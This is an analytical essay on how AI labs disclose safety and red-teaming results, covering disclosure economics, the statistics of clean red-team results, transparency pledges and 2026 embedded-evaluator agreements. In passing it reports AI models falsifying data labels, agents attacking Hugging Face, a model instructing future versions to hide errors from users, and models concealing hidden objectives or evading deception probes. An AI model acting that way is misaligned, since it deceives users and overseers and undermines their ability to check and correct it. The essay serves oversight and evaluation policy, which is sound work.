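Readers of a system card often don't know whether the lab ran a particular test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers might withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. Smith works through the one that matters here, in which a manager may have no information and cannot credibly show this. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

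The same model can describe a developer's safety test. Suppose safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and readers think there is a probability *p* that the developer has a score. The developer wants readers to think as well of its AI model as possible, so it publishes any score above some cut-off *x* and withholds any score below it.

Silent developers then come in two kinds. Those with no score make up 1 − *p* of all developers, and their models would average 1/2. Those hiding a score make up *p*·*x*, and their models average *x*/2. A reader who sees no score should estimate the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

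[(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*·*x*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*·*x*]

A developer whose score is exactly *x* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal *x*. Rearranging gives

*p*·*x*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*x* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

and the solution is *x* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Readers' probability that the developer holds a score | Scores that the developer withholds | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a score |
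|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% |

When readers think there is a 50% chance that a score exists, a developer can hide the worst 41% of scores, and most silent developers have no score to hide. When readers are 99% sure that a score exists, the developer can hide only the worst 9%, because readers will assume that silence means a very bad score. When they are certain, it can hide nothing, which is Grossman's result.

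So anyone can reduce what the developer can hide by revealing that a score exists, even without publishing the score. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found something similar in a later model. The more likely investors were to learn whether a company had received information, the less the company withheld.

This is a good argument for letting evaluators disclose that a report exists and how many pages or findings it has. It is also a reason to mark redactions with black bars and redaction statements rather than remove the text and close the gap.

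### How labs differ from the model

The biggest difference is probably that publishing a red-team result has a cost. Smith also presents a model in which everyone knows that the company has the information, but disclosing it costs a fixed amount *c*. Developers disclose only scores above some cut-off *x*. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those who stay silent have an average score of *x*/2. A developer at the cut-off gets *x* − *c* from disclosing and *x*/2 from staying silent. These are equal at the cut-off, so *x* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, a developer can hide any score below 0.2, even from readers who know the score exists.

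Publishing details of red-team tests can help attackers and reveal trade secrets, so a reader who sees a redaction shouldn't assume the worst. Readers should be more suspicious when publishing the missing item, such as the number of testers, would have done little harm. Smith notes that companies frequently redact contracts they have to file with US securities regulators. Everyone knows that those contracts contain the missing terms, so the harm from disclosing them explains the redactions better than readers' doubt about whether the information exists.

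The model also treats *p* as fixed, but a lab decides which tests to run. If readers punish labs for withholding bad results, a lab may skip a test it expects to go badly and then truthfully report that it has no result. Revealing that reports exist would strengthen this temptation. A disclosure rule would work better if it also required labs to run some of the tests.

Readers may also be less suspicious than the model assumes. A customer comparing two chatbots may not notice that one card has no jailbreak results, let alone estimate how likely it is that the lab has some. If most readers ignore such omissions, a lab loses little by withholding results.

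Labs can also be more candid than Dye's model predicts. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits, and that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often they do it. OpenAI disclosed that its automated search had found new kinds of jailbreaks, although few readers would have known to ask about them. A reader who applied Dye's model strictly would probably be too harsh on a lab with that record and too trusting of one whose published scores nobody can verify.

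### What a complete report could prove

Even if a lab withheld nothing, readers could learn only some of what they want to know from a red-team exercise. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, tries to calculate how much a single result should change a reader's mind.

The analysis compares two possibilities. Either the model is risky and produces harmful output at a rate *h*, or it is acceptable and does so at half that rate. If a test of *n* prompts finds nothing, the reader divides the probability of that result for the risky model by its probability for the acceptable one:

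[(1 − *h*) / (1 − *h*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reported result if the model is risky, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not. Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is risky by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so the reader learns almost nothing when the ratio is near 1.

A test that finds no harmful responses is strong evidence about a common failure but almost worthless for a rare one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is risky, and the model then gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a risky model would respond harmfully to 1% of prompts, this result divides the odds of risk by about 14, and the reader's estimate should fall to about 7%. If a risky model would respond harmfully to only 0.1% of prompts, the result multiplies the odds by 0.77,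 and the estimate should fall to about 44%.

The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of independent prompts that a clean test needs.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds of risk | *h* = 1% | *h* = 0.1% | *h* = 0.01% | *h* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

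How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the regulator needs the evidence in the table's bottom row. For a model that would assist with a catastrophe once in 10,000 requests, that means more than 92,000 test prompts without a harmful response.

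Kaur assumes that a test could feasibly include at most 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is risky. Kaur doesn't claim that any category of weapons-related harm is this rare, since nobody has measured most of these rates well. The limit is also a judgement, and automated attackers can make far more than 100,000 attempts, although many will be variations on one another. The figures also depend on comparing the risky model with one that fails half as often. If the comparison were with a model that never failed, a test would need roughly half as many prompts.

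Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a risky model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts carries about 1.4 times as much information as one failure. Both results suggest that the model is acceptable, because a risky model should produce about five failures in that test and an acceptable one between two and three.

When the question is whether a model can do something at all, a single failure can be enough to answer it. If testers get working instructions for a weapon out of a model and can reproduce the result, they have shown that the model is capable of it, but no number of unsuccessful attempts would prove that it is incapable.

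The analysis also covers human red-teamers. The strength of their evidence depends on how often their method succeeds against a risky model compared with an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is risky by 9. Getting the same reduction from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign breaks 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that single one. Because the success rate against risky models is the same in both cases, a reader also needs the rate against acceptable models to tell them apart.

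The same reasoning applies to the four firms that attacked Astra. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each firm would break a poorly defended model 90% of the time and a well-defended one 10% of the time. Four independent failures would reduce the odds that Astra is poorly defended by a factor of more than 6,000. If each firm would break the poorly defended model only 30% of the time, the factor would be less than 3. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how the firms did against a model with known weaknesses. Kaur calls such a test a positive control and notes that labs routinely build suitable models but almost never report the results.

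A large test can still cover the wrong prompts. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks were designed to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, so this result doesn't show that they are bad. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show how well they imitate attackers.

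Comparisons between models are harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. The attacks also have to be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of safety. According to Kaur, it concludes that the conditions for comparing these rates are rarely met.

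Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, that the underlying rule dates from 1983, and that the harm rates are assumptions, partly because labs publish so few. In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact numbers of both failures and trials. The newest Anthropic card in the review dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't cover the Astra card. The basic advice is still sound, because labs already have most of the numbers they would need to publish.

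### Claims that testing behavior can't settle

Some laws and voluntary codes call for information from developers about properties that may never appear in a test, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that red-teaming can't show that such a property is absent, however well the testers do it. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one.

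In Kaur's terms, a clean result is then equally probable for both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and more testing doesn't help. This argument is convincing if a model hides its objective perfectly, but less so if it sometimes slips, because a large test could reveal the slip, much as Apollo caught Astra falsifying data labels 17 times in 10,000 runs. The argument therefore depends partly on how well models can recognise tests and behave consistently in them.

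Seth and Sankarapu distinguish such claims from ones that tests handle well. They think behavioral tests are sufficient to show that a model has a particular capability, or to set bounds on its bias or its robustness against specified inputs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argued that risks from human misuse may be easier to evaluate than risks from misaligned systems, where evaluation may prove intractable. Most of the jailbreak results in system cards are about misuse, and more detail there would help readers a lot. Even publishing every transcript would help much less in determining whether a model has a hidden objective.

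The paper defines the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to check a claim and the access that independent verifiers have. It ranks access on five levels, from querying a model and reading its documentation, through partial and then full access to its internals, to inspection under state authority. It then codes 21 documents. Seventeen are laws, codes and other governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are comparison cases, including a vetoed California bill and the labs' own safety frameworks.

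They found no case in which verifiers had enough access to check every claim. Sixteen of the 21 cases are rated amber, meaning that better access arrangements could partly close the gap. Three, including California's SB-53, are red because verifying their claims would require access that independent verifiers don't have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify did best, with a partly green rating, because it mostly covers things that a test can measure, such as bias and robustness against specified inputs.

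The counts deserve less weight than the argument. The two researchers checked only four of the 21 cases against the primary texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. The paper's text mentions four red cases, but its table has three. The coding also doesn't quite fit the paper's definition, under which the gap depends on the kind of evidence a law accepts. The paper records SB-53 as accepting behavioral tests and documentation, which verifiers can often review, but codes it red because that evidence can't support the law's broader claims about catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable objection to the law, but it means the red rating reflects a judgement about the law's claims rather than how much access verifiers have.

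The coding also assumes that evaluators had the access typical of voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. METR has since read raw chains of thought at four companies and internal code at OpenAI, so the gap may now be smaller for some claims. But Seth and Sankarapu think claims about hidden objectives require examining the computations inside a model, and reading chains of thought or code doesn't do that.

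Seth and Sankarapu cite some evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal deception. In experiments, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results came from prepared scenarios in which the researchers knew which responses were deceptive. A developer could also train a model so that the probe no longer flags its responses, without making it more honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that internal evidence might prove as fragile as behavioral evidence, so they propose voluntary trials rather than a legal requirement.

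Aviation and medicine also rely on tests that can't prove the absence of every fault. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these fields differ because engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and because physics or chemistry limits what these products can do. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of frontier models. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught models with hidden objectives before release by testing behavior alone.

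## Earlier promises to publish, and how they were kept

Since 2023, AI companies have repeatedly promised to publish more about their safety tests. In September 2026, several also promised to admit embedded evaluators. How well they kept the earlier promises is some guide to whether they will keep the new ones.

Readers can better test a promise of transparency by asking whom it binds, exactly what those parties will publish and by when, by what standard readers can judge the result, and who could see a breach.

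A lab that promises to "share safety results regularly" could keep that promise by publishing one refusal rate a year. A promise to publish the success rate and the number of attempts for every outside red-team exercise within 30 days of a model's release would be easier to check, because readers would know which numbers to look for and when. But only the lab and its testers would know if the lab had left out an entire exercise.

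### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023, as part of voluntary commitments to the White House, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to publish a report on every significant new model they released publicly. Each report would include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). The promise was fairly clear about what they would publish, but it set no deadline. It also applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and didn't specify whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release.

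The next pledge came in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies from several continents promised public transparency about their approaches to safety, according to the UK government. The government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025.

One part of the Seoul agreement was easy to check. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the next summit. A safety framework is a document on how a company will measure the risks of its most advanced models. The summit took place in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could look for the frameworks on the companies' websites that month.

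The general promise of transparency was much weaker. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes this judgment itself, and an outsider would usually need to see the withheld information to show that the judgment was wrong.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

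Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release "experimental". It published a short model card about three weeks later. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 entry, Google considered the model a "Preview" and planned to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. Google published the report for this family that summer.

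This explanation is partly reasonable, because a report on an early version may soon be out of date. But the public was already using the model, and a weakness in its safeguards could harm them whatever Google called the release. The label also let Google decide when the wait for a report would begin. Google did publish, so it is fairest to say that it kept the White House promise late.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it wouldn't publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the White House promise depends on what "current" means. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, so the promise covered it if the frontier stayed where it was in July 2023. If the frontier moved with each release, OpenAI could reply that its own reasoning models were already ahead. But a lab could then release its strongest model first and owe no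 reports on the weaker ones that followed. The fixed reading seems to fit a list that names GPT-4 better, and on that reading OpenAI broke its promise.

OpenAI's explanation also makes more sense for tests of dangerous abilities than for tests of jailbreaking. If a stronger model can't help a novice make a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either, so testing the weaker one would add little. But a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak. OpenAI published a card for two other models, o3 and o4-mini, in the same week, so lack of time doesn't explain the decision. The Future of Life Institute counted 31.5 pages in that card, 16 of them on severe risks.

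xAI missed a deadline that it had set for itself. It published a draft safety framework in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. That date passed in May 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* mentions. The final version appeared in August. This promise did well on the five questions, because it named a company, a document and a date, and outsiders noticed within days that xAI had missed it.

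In July, between the missed deadline and the final framework, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Outside testers then found that the model would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents. The omission was probably worse for safety than anything Google or OpenAI had left out that spring, but it is hard to name a promise that xAI broke. xAI had not joined the White House commitments, and the Seoul agreement's deadline applied to frameworks, not to reports on each model. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August.

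A report published on time can still describe a slightly different model from the one released. OpenAI ran some of its severe-risk tests on near-final versions of o1, an earlier reasoning model. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told CNBC in an interview carried by NBC Los Angeles that the later changes were too minor to require new tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly. None of the pledges required a lab to test the exact version it released.

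### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page for safety results. There, the company promised to share metrics "on an ongoing basis", not only when it launched a model, and to update the page "periodically". This is a good idea because a lab can change a model or its safeguards after launch, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks.

The hub covered four kinds of test: disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations (false claims that a model makes up) and how well a model ranks conflicting instructions. Some of the jailbreak prompts came from human red-teamers and others from StrongReject, a public benchmark. For the StrongReject prompts, OpenAI reported how safely the model behaved against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. With 30 techniques, only the three most effective would count, so a model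 that resisted the other 27 could still score zero. This measure is stricter and more useful than an average over all 30.

OpenAI described the results on its Safety Evaluations Hub as a "snapshot" and a subset of its safety evaluations. Readers could compare "various OpenAI models", but OpenAI didn't promise to add every new one. At launch, the hub included results for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier without a system card. Those results partly made up for the missing card, but the hub's four kinds of test did not cover dangerous capabilities.

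It is hard to tell when OpenAI last updated the hub without a dated list of changes. One copy gives the launch day as the date of the last update, but that copy may be old. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outside tutorial, names a version of a factual-accuracy test that the copy doesn't mention, which suggests that OpenAI revised the page at least once.

Even with a reliable date for the page's last update, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise to update it "periodically", because the word sets no interval. If the last update were a year old, OpenAI could still say it had kept the promise.

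By November 2026, OpenAI also had a page for its recent safety documents, *Deployment safety*. It lists new system cards and several updates to earlier ones, including an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These updates partly fulfill OpenAI's promise for the hub. But a lab that reports only when it changes a model will miss some of the risk, because attackers can get better at breaking a model that hasn't changed. To measure that risk, OpenAI would have to repeat its jailbreak tests on a schedule and publish the results even when it had nothing new to release.

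### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has made the most detailed promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite added measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main one was a regular risk report, which also covers models that only the company's own staff use.

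The terms have changed a little since February. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the situation on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. The policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons, but says the list is not exhaustive.

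Anthropic has published its reports on schedule so far. The first came out in February and the second on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report covered the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier. The next is due by mid-February 2027. In April, Anthropic also published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

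All these reports have had cuts. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not its subject. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that METR could read and the public could not. In the April report, Anthropic explained that it had cut text that could increase misuse or was commercially sensitive. By itself, this general explanation doesn't tell readers which reason applied to which cut. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the redaction rules since the previous report, so Anthropic was still developing the rules while applying them.

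The August report also corrected the February one. Constantin (2026) reported, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that Anthropic had left the filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary. In February, Anthropic had listed such filters among its protections and called the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it revised that assessment for the worse.

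This is good evidence that the promise has some effect. The policy requires Anthropic to report noteworthy departures from the protections it has described, and the company reported an embarrassing one. But outsiders could not have found the gap themselves, and for months even Anthropic's own account of its safeguards was wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi writes that he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to. He adds that this assumes the company isn't silently omitting the worst of it.

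Anthropic says it will "work toward" a practice of comprehensive public review, but it must arrange an outside review only if a report meets both of two conditions. The report must cover a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions must be so significant that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) can decide that the redactions are that significant.

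If both conditions hold, the terms are good. The reviewer would receive a nearly unredacted report and assess whether the cuts were justified and whether they affected any disagreement with Anthropic. The reviewer could publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. Anthropic would ask for the review within 30 days.

The threshold is high. It is met if models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. METR's autumn estimate of the speedup was also roughly a doubling, though against a different baseline, so Anthropic may soon have to decide whether the duty applies. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review. Zvi noted that it had not requested one for the August report and thought it should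 next time. METR reviewed parts of that report, but its review of the section on automated research appeared 12 weeks after the report was published.

Anthropic's employees can spot a breach more easily than the public can, because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report. Staff can also report violations anonymously. An employee who thought a redaction hid something important could object, though the public might never hear of it. Anthropic also promises an outside check, about once a year, on whether it followed the policy's procedures.

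In February, Anthropic set a goal for its own red-teaming. It aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Unusually, the goal had a date and a standard for success. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the original goal didn't include a promise to publish the report on it.

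The table applies the five questions to the main promises.

| Promise, and whom it binds | What they will publish | By when | Standard | Who could see a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House reports (signatories) | Safety evaluations and adversarial test results | No deadline | A list of topics | Anyone, if the model is clearly in scope | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; broken for GPT-4.1 if it was in scope |
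| Seoul transparency (signatories) | Their approaches to safety | No deadline | Each company weighs benefit against harm | Mostly insiders | Too vague to break |
| Final safety framework (xAI) | One document | May 2025 | Set by xAI | Anyone | Kept about three months late |
| Safety hub (OpenAI) | Some of its test results | "Periodically" | OpenAI chooses the tests | Nobody, without a fixed interval | Too vague to break |
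| Risk reports (Anthropic) | Risks and safeguards, with redactions marked | Every three to six months | A list of required contents | Anyone for dates; insiders for omissions | Dates kept so far |

The promises without dates had the fewest clear breaches, so a lab's record can look better because it promised less. xAI's record on its framework looks worse than OpenAI's on the hub partly because xAI set a deadline.

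### Promises that their author can rewrite

A promise to publish matters most when the lab would rather not keep it. If the lab can rewrite the promise at that point, readers should treat it more like a forecast of what the lab will probably do.

Anthropic has had nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of which took effect between February and July 2026. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes a record of the differences, which makes changes easy to see. But Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

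Some policy changes have followed a missed requirement. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was short, and Anthropic says it improved the tests. To avoid rushed work, the new policy extended the interval to six months, so outsiders could expect evaluations half as often.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy went much further. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the rewrite, version 3, Anthropic separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone. It argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The earlier commitment was about safeguards,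 not publication, but the change shows that Anthropic can rewrite even the central commitment of its policy.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change to the policy broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might. It concedes that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding. Both are probably right, because Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy but still took away something people had relied on.

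The best argument for letting a lab revise its policy is that evaluation methods change. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. If Anthropic had promised to publish those scores indefinitely, it could now keep that promise while giving readers almost no information. OpenAI gives the same reason for updating the tests on its hub.

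Labs that can't change a promise may also keep it in name only. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. It welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

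These are good reasons to let a lab replace its tests, but much weaker reasons to let it change its publication dates, stop marking redactions or reduce a reviewer's access, because none of these depends on the latest evaluation methods. Zvi accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, but wants much stronger justification for doing so, especially when an event is about to trigger one of them. A lab could partly meet this standard by keeping the freedom to replace any test immediately, but having weaker publication terms take effect only after its next report.

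## The 2026 promise of embedded evaluators, and the terms agreed

AI companies' promises in autumn 2026 mainly concern who gets into a lab, and only indirectly what the public gets to read. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to have independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for OpenAI. Altman's phrase was "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. He made the pledge after the public learned how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

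Neither phrase has a settled meaning. Employees can usually search the company's internal chat and ask a colleague an awkward question, but probably few can see everything. METR was more precise in October, writing in a passage that Mother Jones quotes that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". A lab's own staff could check an evaluator's permissions against that description.

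The terms of publication matter to readers at least as much as the terms of access, because a lab could fully keep a pledge of access while the public learned almost nothing. An evaluator could work among the engineers for months, learn exactly how well the safeguards work, and be allowed to publish only one paragraph. The summer exercise by METR and Redwood came fairly close to this, since the testers had deep access and the public got a short post.

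OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors on 22 September, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the document lists four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is OpenAI's "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case makes specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Another area is the safeguards, including whether they withstand jailbreaks.

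Within ten days of Altman's pledge, OpenAI wrote that assessors should be able to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". It also wanted time for labs to fix problems before findings were published, and the right to request redactions, so assessors could expect some limits on what they could publish.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". That commitment is much easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. An outsider who spent a week reading documents about one filter, without anything like an employee's access, would arguably have made an independent assessment of a safety control.

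The evaluators, METR and Redwood, said in their 22 October post that they expected greater transparency in future evaluations, but this expectation is not binding on anyone. In a statement reported by The Straits Times the same day, OpenAI said only that the findings would help shape "future research collaborations" with METR and others.

### The agreements of 16 November

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. The post also covers protocols for the work, including secure on-site conditions, disputes, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and publication.

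| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What is happening inside models during training? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
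| Staff and time | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers, working inside OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only preliminarily | On-site staff for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, code, training data, and records of flagged behaviour | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Model versions, recorded attempts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety-case documents |
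| What the public should get | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | Findings, after redaction of confidential information | A report on released models only |
| Talking to employees | Staff on OpenAI's approved list | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Covered by OpenAI's general protocol | Not among the listed terms |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions, and reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task.)

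Apollo's assignment is the largest that the parties have described. OpenAI has asked it to assess four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims. If all six people work full time for four months, they will have about 17 times as much working time as the two testers had in the three-week summer exercise.

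The extra time should improve the work. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate [their] analysis to AI agents", according to their report, quoted in Mother Jones. They considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. A team of six could read more of the evidence itself.

But Apollo's four claims are mostly denials, so a clean result will be only as strong as the search behind it, and that search is limited. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. OpenAI has already disclosed that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. It could matter a lot whether Apollo's selection includes that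 model and period, so readers should look for this in the first report.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can set its own priorities and revise its experiments, but within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI deserves credit for the footnote, because it lets anyone compare what METR asked for with what it got. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though finding no misbehaviour there would be weak evidence about a smaller run with different tasks and rewards.

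The second METR assessment would cover the same subject as the summer exercise, OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI says it and METR have "preliminarily agreed" to the assessment. Of the assessments, this one could most directly satisfy the hope METR and Redwood expressed in October, because readers could compare two sets of terms for the same kind of work.

Goodfire's role looks more like a service to OpenAI than an outside review. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and it will help debug training runs. This work may do more for safety than a published report would, but Goodfire would have trouble giving an independent opinion of a training run it had helped repair. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that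 Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it is unusual for an assessor to work for a client that might still want to buy it.

Goodfire's promise to the public is the least specific of any assessor's. This is unfortunate because outsiders probably need to examine a model's internal activity to find out whether it has a hidden objective, and Goodfire has the most relevant tools for doing so.

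Transluce's visit is the shortest of those with a stated length, but Transluce has published the most detailed account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will use at least one internal-only model and read raw chains of thought, as well as a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can also use some of their own tools and tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and a workspace. The two intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

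One of Transluce's terms deserves to be widely copied. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Without this term, readers could mistake a partial set of records for a complete one. If Transluce asks for the transcripts of ten training runs and gets seven, for example, readers will learn that three are missing, even if they never learn what was in them.

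### What Apollo can publish, compared with October

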